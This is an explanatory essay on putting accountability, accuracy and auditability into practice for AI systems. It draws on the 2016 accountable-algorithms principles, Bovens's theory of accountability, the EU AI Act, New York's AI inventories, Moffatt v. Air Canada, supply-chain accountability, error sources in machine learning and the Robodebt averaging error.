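# Putting accountability, accuracy and auditability into practice in AI

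## What the three principles require and where they come from

Accountability, accuracy and auditability are principles for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). They matter most where a system makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, what price a customer sees or what sentence a defendant receives. Accountability means that the people behind a system must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Accuracy is the duty to find a system's sources of error and uncertainty, record them and tell others about them, which is broader than scoring well on a test. Auditability means that outsiders can examine how a system behaves and check what the organisation tells them about it.

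### The 2016 principles

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) is an early and unusually concrete statement of these ideas. Thirteen researchers, eleven at universities and one each at Google and Microsoft Research, wrote the short document for developers and product managers. Its premise is that people design algorithms and the data behind them, so a human is always ultimately responsible and "the algorithm did it" is not an excuse.

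Diakopoulos and Friedler drafted the principles with colleagues over several months in 2016 and presented them in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, published in MIT Technology Review on 17 November. Eleven of the group's thirteen members had also taken part in a July seminar on the responsible use of data at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In the seminar report by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, the computer scientist Wolfgang Nejdl asks whether five principles could guide future big-data applications. He answers that they could serve as general guidelines but not as an effective constraint, because the applications are too diverse and their aims conflict too often, a difficulty that remains ten years later.

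Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues treat accountability as the aim from which they derive five principles, rather than as one of the five. They describe it as an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions and to mitigate harm. Responsibility requires a visible route to redress (a way for an affected person to have a decision explained, corrected or compensated) and a designated person inside the organisation who must fix problems promptly. Explainability requires explanations in non-technical terms, and fairness requires that decisions have no discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups. The other two principles are accuracy and auditability.

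The accuracy principle is an instruction to "identify, log, and articulate sources of error and uncertainty" in the algorithm and its data, so that people can foresee the expected and worst-case results and plan for them. It sets no minimum level of accuracy. A CV-screening tool that misjudges one applicant in five could satisfy it as written if its developer knew where the mistakes arose, recorded them and warned employers. Even a tool that misjudges only one in a hundred would fail if nobody had looked into why.

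Under the suggested first steps, a team draws a random sample of its data early in development, checks the sample by hand and publishes the error rate. It runs a sensitivity analysis, which relates uncertainty in the outputs to uncertainty in the inputs. It also gives people a way to correct errors in the input data, the training data or the decisions, and works out how to state the margin of error for each decision.

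Auditability requires the developer to let interested third parties "probe, understand, and review the behavior of the algorithm". Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues say developers can do this through detailed documentation, a suitable application programming interface (API, a channel through which outside software can query the system) and permissive terms of use. Without permissive terms, a researcher who sends thousands of automated queries may be in breach of contract. Diakopoulos and colleagues add that if a system learns from data, outsiders also need a sample of that data.

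They also see two obstacles. Some information is too sensitive for public inspection, and outsiders who learn how a system works may manipulate it. They leave the question of manipulation to the developer, but for sensitive information they suggest inspection by a designated third party instead of the public. Diakopoulos and Friedler compare this private auditing with the auditing of accounts.

The principles are deliberately open in other respects so that they apply broadly. The text has no schedule for audits, no criteria for passing one and no penalty for refusing. The social impact statement adds some procedure. In it, the creators of an algorithm answer a set of questions under each principle, such as who is responsible if the product harms users, who has the power to order changes, and what the realistic worst cases are. The creators revisit the statement at least three times (at the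 design stage, before launch and after launch) and publish it when the system launches.

The repetition is useful because the answers change. At the design stage, a team can only forecast its errors. Before launch it has test results, and after launch it has complaints, corrections and real users, who may differ greatly from those represented in the test data. Still, the organisation writes the statement about itself, and no outsider has the right to demand a better answer.

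### Accountability as a relation

That missing outsider is central to the definition of accountability that researchers on algorithms most often borrow, which comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, was writing about European government and found the word so overused that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

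The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. The obligation to give an account may be formal, as before a court, or informal. An actor may also impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit.

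Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens insists that sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences", however, because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in securing redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can only expose mismanagement and recommend improvements, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An AI auditor is often in the same position, and the value of the audit then depends on who reads it.

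In the later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that promises to be accountable is usually claiming the virtue, and that claim seems hard to check. The mechanism is easier to check because one can ask which forum the company answers to, what that forum may demand and what it can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ethics and accountability in practice* applies the mechanism sense to AI developers, and that sense is more useful here. By that standard, the 2016 definition covers the actor's side fairly well but includes little about the forum.

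Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied Bovens's scheme to algorithms. She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, selected 93 core ones and sorted their arguments by actor, forum, the relationship between them, the content of the account and its consequences. Her resulting definition adds that the account is networked. Decision makers, developers and users each answer for part of a system, at different stages of its life, and often to different forums.

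Publishing information does not create such a relation. Suppose a city uses a scoring system to rank 5,000 applicants for social housing. It posts a full technical description on its website, along with a test result showing that the system puts 4 percent of applicants, or about 200, in the wrong place in the ranking. Nobody has to read the page, the housing department does not have to reply to those who do, and an applicant who suspects an error cannot make anyone open their file. If the city council then empowers a committee to summon the head of the department, ask what causes the errors and suspend the system if the answers are poor, the department becomes accountable, even though the published information is the same.

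Publication still helped, because the committee would not have known what to ask without it. Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability but not accountability itself, because disclosure does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. Kemper and Kolkman similarly conclude in *Transparent to whom* (2018) that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

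### Who audits whom, and with what

Decisions that involve AI usually involve two organisations. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or services. In European law the developer is the "provider", as the law firm Orrick notes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The 2016 document addresses a single "you" who both builds and deploys, which no longer fits a hospital that buys software to rank patients on its waiting list. The software firm has the training data and test results, while the hospital knows what happened to the patients, so an auditor needs access to both to see all the evidence.

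An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and it ends in a reported conclusion. People also use the word loosely for any outside test, including an evaluation, which tests what a system does. For example, a researcher is doing an evaluation if they send 1,000 invented CVs through a screening tool, identical except for the applicants' names, and count the invitations. Those counts may be the best evidence in an audit, but an auditor may also need to know who approved the tool and whether anybody read the complaints, which test CVs can't show. Much of what the 2016 document calls public auditing is evaluation by these definitions.

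Audits also differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, an organisation examines its own system, using staff who did not build it. They can often see code, data and internal messages that no outsider will get, even before release, but they report to the employer whose work they are judging. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer and deployer examines the system. If the auditor gets enough access to reach a conclusion, that conclusion carries more weight with the public.

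Either kind of audit depends on work done much earlier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* divides accountability into answerability (who must answer for an outcome) and auditability (how others can hold them to account). Under its guidance, teams record where their data came from, what governance steps they took, and who was accountable for each part, including parts bought from suppliers. In one of its examples, a rejected job applicant asks whether the software that filtered the CVs was biased. The employer can answer properly only if the team logged its design choices and its measures against bias at the time.

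The same case shows how the principles depend on one another. An auditor investigating the complaint needs to know which version of the filter rejected the applicant. If nobody was responsible for keeping the log, there is probably no log, and the audit stalls. If the log exists and the auditor finds that the filter marks down people with gaps in their employment, someone must be able to change the filter or withdraw it. Otherwise the filter will stay in use unchanged, even though the audit report is accurate. Diakopoulos and Friedler suggest giving a member of the technical team "the internal power and resources to change the system" and publishing that person's contact details.

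Accuracy and auditability depend on accountability too. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that accountability is the key concept, since transparency and the other ideals have little effect unless somebody has to answer for neglecting them. That seems right, but a forum with no error records and no means of examining the system can only rely on the actor's own account.

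### From principles to law

Similar lists soon followed. USACM, the US policy council of the computing society ACM, issued a parallel set of principles in 2017 and wanted developers to address them in every phase of development and deployment. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satirical paper about standards of this kind, groups the 2016 principles with codes that Google and other major technology companies published in 2018. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that include accountability. The OECD also lists the 2016 document in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it neither vets nor endorses the entries, and this one has no recorded use cases. The vocabulary certainly spread, and did so faster than the practice, but it is hard to establish how far the later texts derive from the 2016 one.

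Most of these codes are not binding. Williams and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI that tells developers to respect people's autonomy but doesn't define autonomy or provide any means of enforcement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, goes further by making accountability a guiding principle. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Scholarship Reporter* relayed the objection that the regulation's mechanisms are poorly suited to algorithms, because they are complex and often work on groups, which makes their risks harder to interpret and explain.

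The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, turns parts of all three principles into legal duties. It bans some practices, imposes transparency rules on others, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, with separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. Annex III of the Act covers stand-alone high-risk uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Developers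 of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer whose hiring tool was on the market before December 2027 may therefore keep using it outside the high-risk rules unless the developer significantly changes its design.

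## Deciding who answers for an AI system

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, organisations largely have to decide for themselves who answers for an AI system. An organisation can do this in six steps. It lists the systems it uses, names one owner for each, and gives that person the authority to change or stop the system. It then divides the duties between developer and deployer, opens a channel for complaints, and plans how it would withdraw the system. The order matters because nobody can own a system that isn't on the list, and a complaint achieves little if it reaches someone who can't change the system.

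### Listing the systems

New York State has struggled even to make an inventory of its AI systems. In April 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who audits public bodies, reported on the use of AI at four state agencies between January 2019 and November 2024. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, he found that the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which sets AI policy for the other agencies, had no inventory of their systems. ITS's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, contrary to what ITS had determined.

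The agencies had also done little to check the systems they knew about. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that the corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but had no formal plan to reduce bias or measure the error rate. The vendor claimed to have mitigated bias, but the auditors could not verify that the mitigation had worked. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed their systems for accuracy or fairness.

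ITS published the state's first inventory on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies appear in it, with 19 programs between them. The inventory omits the motor vehicle department's facial recognition, which has been in use since 2010. State contract records show that the State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor, but only the homeland security department listed it. The director of ITS guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". Agencies may ask to withhold a tool for safety or privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the gaps are deliberate.

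Part of the trouble is that agencies report on themselves under a vague definition. The state asked them to report AI that could "directly impact the public" and left out purely internal tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that software for ranking grant applications or flagging cases for investigation may seem routine and internal, yet could reasonably count as affecting the public. It seems safer to list every system first and sort by effect afterwards. Someone other than the reporting department should then compare the list with contracts and purchasing records. This check will still miss free tools and any AI features that suppliers add to software the organisation already has.

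New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation published its fourth annual report on the algorithmic tools used by city agencies, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, in 2026. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. The entries describe each tool's purpose, data, vendor, frequency of use and degree of autonomy. One covers a model that helps the child protection agency choose about 3,000 of its 50,000 yearly investigations for a quality review. That entry gives a reader enough detail to ask good questions, but it names a division of the agency and no individual.

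In August 2026, DiNapoli still judged the city's inventory incomplete and criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). His office was following up on a 2023 audit, and the city had only partly carried out each of that audit's three recommendations. The unfinished work includes requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

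### Naming an owner who can stop the system

Each system on the list needs one named owner. A committee can advise, but when three managers share a system, each can easily assume that another is reading the complaints. The owner's job is to know who does what, give an account when a forum asks for one, and act when something goes wrong. The owner doesn't have to understand every part of the technology or take the blame for every fault.

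The owner of an AI system needs the authority to act, as Diakopoulos and Friedler recognised in 2016. This requires a budget for fixes, a contact at the supplier who will respond, and written permission to switch the system off without first asking a superior. An organisation can test this with a simple drill. If the owner orders a shutdown on Friday evening and the system is still running on Monday, the owner lacks that authority in practice.

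A department that is assigned a risk also needs the means to manage it. New York's Labor Department uses Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, to help job seekers, and Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening practices. When a state senator asked the director of ITS in February 2026 how his office was managing such risks, he replied that it could help but that the Labor Department was "responsible for taking the risk". Zou reports that ITS has since dropped a provision for certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess risks with ITS. It is now fairly clear that the Labor Department answers for the platform, but the department will find it hard to examine a commercial hiring system on its own and has probably lost help it needed.

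### A chatbot with three organisations behind it

Suppose a city's licensing department wants a chatbot to answer shopkeepers' questions about permits. It buys one from a small software firm, which built it on a large language model (an AI model that generates text) that another company supplies through an API. The department is the deployer. The software firm is the chatbot's developer, and the other company is the underlying model's developer.

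The department enters the chatbot in its inventory and names the head of permits as its owner. It must then divide the duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Here, only the model company knows what its training data contains. The software firm writes the model's standing instructions and connects it to the department's web pages. The department knows the permit rules and hears from shopkeepers. These facts suggest the following division.

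| Matter | Who answers | What the department needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model company | A description of the data and its known gaps; notice before the model changes |
| Configuration | Software firm; the department's owner approves changes | A record of the settings and the right to reverse a change |
| Monitoring | Department for the content of answers; software firm for technical faults | Access to conversations and regular fault reports |
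| Wrong answers | Department towards the public; the firm that caused the error towards the department | Contract terms on liability and deadlines for fixes |
| Redress | Department | Staff with the power to reverse a decision or pay compensation |

Now suppose the chatbot tells 60 café owners that they may renew an outdoor seating permit after it expires, and each loses $500 of trade while the permit is lapsed. The cause could be an outdated page on the department's website, a setting that the software firm chose, or an update to the model. The department needs to find out which, but the café owners don't have to, because they dealt with the city. The city should compensate them and then take up the cause with its suppliers. Before it signs the contract, the city should know that if the software firm's liability is capped at $5,000, the city will bear at least $25,000 of the $30,000 loss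 even when the firm was at fault.

The department could put a complaint link under every answer that sends the conversation to a member of staff, who must reply by a fixed date and can correct the shopkeeper's case. The owner would read the complaints each week, but these will undercount wrong answers, because many people who receive one never find out it was wrong. New York City still had no formal process for handling the public's concerns about AI systems when DiNapoli reported in August 2026. Under a bill the council passed in 2025, a new oversight office is to set up a protocol for complaints and a public platform for questions about specific tools, according to the summary in the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office was due by June 2026. In August the city said it had budgeted for six posts, and by September it had announced nothing further, Route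 Fifty reports.

The withdrawal plan states what would trigger a shutdown, who decides, and how people will get answers in the meantime. If the chatbot handles 600 questions a day and the telephone staff can take 200 more calls, a shutdown leaves 400 questions a day unanswered. The department could keep its old web pages up to date, arrange for temporary staff, or have the software firm build a way to switch off single topics. Without an arrangement like these, the owner will be very reluctant to stop the chatbot, even with the authority to do so. The same plan also applies if a supplier withdraws the service.

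New York City has a real chatbot of this kind on MyCity, its portal for city services. The city's technology office added it to answer questions about running a business, and in March 2025 extended it to government services generally. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing and did not consistently give accurate answers. The office had spent more than $100 million on the portal through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. It paid one vendor $2.5 million for planning work but could not produce evidence that the vendor had delivered a roadmap or detailed project plans. The office disputed the findings and said it had never expected a final plan from that vendor. These figures concern the whole portal, so they don't establish why the chatbot gave wrong answers,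 but they suggest that the office would also have had trouble finding out why.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small case from Canada tested whether a company can deny responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within the week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

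In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site. He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 of it in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

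The decision is well known but narrow. It comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings do not bind other courts. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal did not consider whether an airline could recover the money from a supplier. Still, its reasoning supports the division of duties in the licensing example, where the deployer answers to the customer whatever happened further up the supply chain.

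### Why responsibility gets lost

Air Canada's argument was an old one. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done through computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She was writing about conventional software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applied the barriers to machine learning.

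"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can easily say who caused a failure. Machine learning involves even more people, because one group frames the problem, others choose the data and train the model, and any of them may use a component that another company trained. An organisation can respond by recording who approved each stage. Cooper and colleagues also recommend auditing every stage instead of only the finished system, so that investigators can connect a harm to the point where it arose. But some failures arise from the way components interact, and in those cases everyone who approved a stage may have done their work properly.

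The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. This habit is more tempting in machine learning, where some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it checks 1,000 patients, it will misjudge about 60, and the developer can say of each one that the system performed as expected. The remedy is to have a named person approve the expected error rate in advance, along with what the organisation will do for the people it misjudges, so that someone is responsible for accepting that rate. This cannot prevent the errors, and an approved rate can itself become an excuse. Still, the habit can weaken. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have accepted unfair discrimination as inherent in machine learning, but many developed methods to reduce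 it instead.

People use the computer as a scapegoat when they blame it as though it had made a moral choice. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An organisation can forbid this in its incident reports by requiring each one to name the decisions that led to the incident and who made them. The risk is that people will then blame whoever was nearest to the incident, who is often the easiest person to name.

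A human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blaming the operator can protect the reputation of the technology. Its cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on operators and pilots who had been working with confusing automated systems.

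Staff can be held responsible for decisions they had little time to consider. If a benefits officer must approve 200 computer recommendations in a seven-hour day, each gets about two minutes. The officer's name is on every decision, but the organisation limited how much thought each could get. It can help by allowing enough time, showing officers the evidence behind each recommendation, making it safe to disagree, and tracking how often they overrule the system. Even so, people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop looking closely, and giving them more authority does not fix that. The manager who set the workload should therefore share responsibility for the decisions with the officer.

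Ownership without liability means claiming strong property rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. A buyer can ask for warranties, access for auditors and compensation for faults, though a small buyer often has to accept a standard contract or go without the software. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which only lawmakers or courts can impose. Under it, the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it, even if no one proves that party was at fault.

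In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that much of the work on accountability is still written as if a single organisation were involved, while most AI now reaches its users through several. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but few beyond that. One of their examples is a company that repackages Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. If the facial recognition works badly for some groups, so will the monitoring, and the university may only learn of it from its students.

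The horizon also undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it. Often the model company knows only the first and the deployer only the second, so nobody can assess the whole. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking the flow of data between companies and having providers check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do. They concede that customer checks reach only a step or two along the chain, and that a chain may change each time the system runs. Providers also have reasons to leave things as they are, because their contracts let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming liability for its effects. Progress since then looks modest, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence about which organisations depend on which others as relatively underdeveloped.

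The practical remedy is for the licensing department to ask the software firm which model and other services the chatbot uses, and to require notice when any of them changes. This lets the department see one step further up the supply chain, but not who labelled the model's training data.

### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Act makes some of this division compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 17 requires the provider (the developer) to run a documented quality-management system. Its written policies and procedures must cover, among other things, design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents and record-keeping. They must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each of these matters. The provider may scale its quality-management system to the size of its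 organisation, but must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, much as Elish's argument implies they should. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of most Annex III systems must tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

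A chatbot that only explains permit rules would probably fall outside these duties, but one that a public authority used to judge who is eligible for welfare benefits would fall within them. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that, under the draft Act, a customer who put a general-purpose service to a high-risk use would also become its legal provider and have to answer for training and testing it had never controlled. Article 25 of the final Act keeps that rule but obliges the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer can then be left with a provider's duties but without the original provider's help.

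Organisations can also adopt a voluntary standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Senior managers must assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself, review the results and correct shortcomings. An annex lists 38 controls, including a process for reporting concerns and an allocation of responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so in a document called the statement of applicability.

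An outside certification body can audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks. The certificate is evidence that the organisation had the required management system and that the auditors, working from samples, found it in operation. This is useful to a buyer because a supplier with named roles and a working process for corrections is more likely to respond when a fault appears.

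A certificate does not show that any particular system is accurate, fair or lawful. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company can follow its procedures and still sell a poor chatbot. A certificate also does not establish compliance with Article 17, for which European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. If the model company in the licensing example holds one for its model development, that certificate does not cover the instructions that the software firm wrote. The department should read the scope printed on the certificate, ask for the statement of applicability, and ask both suppliers for test results on the chatbot it is buying.

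## Finding and recording the sources of error

The owner of an AI system can correct only the errors that somebody has found, and the right correction for an error depends on its source. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few. The other builds a model to pick good lab technicians, using ratings that people had given to CVs, and finds that it favours men. He adds records of women, but nothing changes because the ratings were biased and more ratings of the same kind could not fix that.

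### Where error enters

Suresh and Guttag follow a system from data collection to everyday use and describe seven overlapping sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. They give no table of remedies because a remedy that works in one application may fail in another. A team looking for errors can follow the same path by checking the choice of target, data collection, labels, training, test sets, the setting where the system is used, how people handle its outputs, and change over time.

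The target, which is what the model learns to predict, is often a stand-in for something nobody can observe directly. Criminal risk tools such as COMPAS, which American judges and parole officers may consult, use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Suppose 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit the same offence, and police arrest 40 in the heavily patrolled one and 20 in the other. A model trained on those arrests will treat the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Comparing the arrests with a measure gathered in another way, such as a survey of crime victims, might reveal the mistake, but collecting more arrest records won't.

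Data collection is a source of error when the people or things in the data differ from those the system will be used on. About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it was much worse at recognising subjects such as a bridegroom when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. Developers can check for this problem by comparing the make-up of the data with the places and people the system will serve, and then measuring errors separately for each place and group.

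Labels are the answers a model learns from, and they often come from people's judgement, as in the hiring example. Checking how often two people give the same items the same label is common, but it will not reveal a prejudice they share. A better check for the hiring model is to give raters pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

Choices made during training can add errors even when the data is sound. Developers sometimes prune a model, which means shrinking it by removing parts that seem to contribute little. The smaller model tends to keep what it learned about common cases and lose some of what it learned about rare ones, so its errors on a minority may rise while its overall score hardly changes. Training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data can have a similar effect. A team can detect these problems by comparing the errors for each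 group before and after the change. It should also check whether one model works for every group. General language tools misread the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, partly because words that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. Researchers discovered this by hiring people from the community to interpret the posts.

A test set can hide the same kind of failure. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of Adience and 4.4 percent of IJB-A, two face datasets commonly used for testing. If a system misjudged 35 percent of these women and 1 percent of everyone else, its overall error on Adience would be only about 3.5 percent. Reporting errors by group exposes the problem if the test set contains enough people from each group.

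The setting in which a tool is used can be a source of error, because a tool that works for one purpose may fail at another. Courts have used risk tools, which estimate whether someone will commit another crime, to help decide how long a sentence should be, although they were not designed for this. This kind of mismatch can be found by asking users what they use a system for and comparing their answers with the purpose for which the developer tested it.

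How people handle a system's output also affects the results. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of risk tools in Kentucky, which found that evaluating the tools in isolation had created unrealistic ideas of their benefits. A deployer can test staff and system together by planting known errors among the recommendations in a training exercise. If staff catch only 20 of 50 errors, their review is a weak safeguard.

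Finally, an accurate system may become less accurate over time. Data that represented Boston 30 years ago probably does not represent the city today, and models of word meaning built from one decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities. Using the system can also change the data. If managers watch one factory more closely because it seems to make more mistakes, they will record more mistakes there and see more reason to watch it. Repeating the original test on recent cases at fixed intervals will detect much of the lost accuracy, but to detect the factory problem, managers also need to inspect some randomly chosen factories.

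### Checking a sample of the data

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* includes a hand check of random data but gives no advice on how many records to check or how to interpret the result. Suppose a city's system for ranking social housing applicants uses a file of 200,000 household income records. A clerk draws 400 records at random, compares each with payslips or tax papers, and finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 20 divided by 400, or 5 percent.

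Another random 400 might have contained 14 errors or 27, so the city should state a range as well. A standard way to calculate one is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share of the sample that is wrong, *n* is the size of the sample, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.6 percent, or roughly 6,500 to 15,200 wrong records in the whole file. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Checking four times as many records makes the interval about half as wide. If the clerk had checked 1,600 records and found 80 wrong, it would have run from about 4.0 to 6.2 percent.

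A sample like this can easily miss errors concentrated in a small group. If one branch office entered all of its 500 records wrongly, the clerk's 400 records would contain on average one from that office, and there is about a 37 percent chance that they would contain none. Even if one turned up, it would look like any other mistake. The city can guard against this by drawing a separate sample from each office and from each group that might have unusual incomes, such as self-employed people. It must then weight each sample by the size of its group to calculate the overall rate.

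The sample also provides no information about households missing from the file. A misspelt street and a misplaced decimal point each count as one error, unless the clerk records how serious each error is. A record that matches its payslip exactly can still mislead, depending on how the system uses it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It applied the wrong rule to largely correct records. The system was rule-based, so none of its errors came from machine learning. The Department of Human Services began pilots in 2015, launched the full online version in September 2016 and stopped raising debts solely by its central method in November 2019.

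The department compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that each person declared while on benefit. When the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. Wherever this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

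A person might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose the job, and claim benefit for the second half while earning nothing. Their income for the year is 13 × A$1,500 = A$19,500, which averages A$750 for each of the year's 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$750 | A$750 |

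The person truthfully declared no income while on benefit, but the system assigned them earnings of A$750 a fortnight for the same period. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, they would appear to have been overpaid A$300 every fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$3,900, although they owe nothing. The department also added a penalty of 10 percent to debts.

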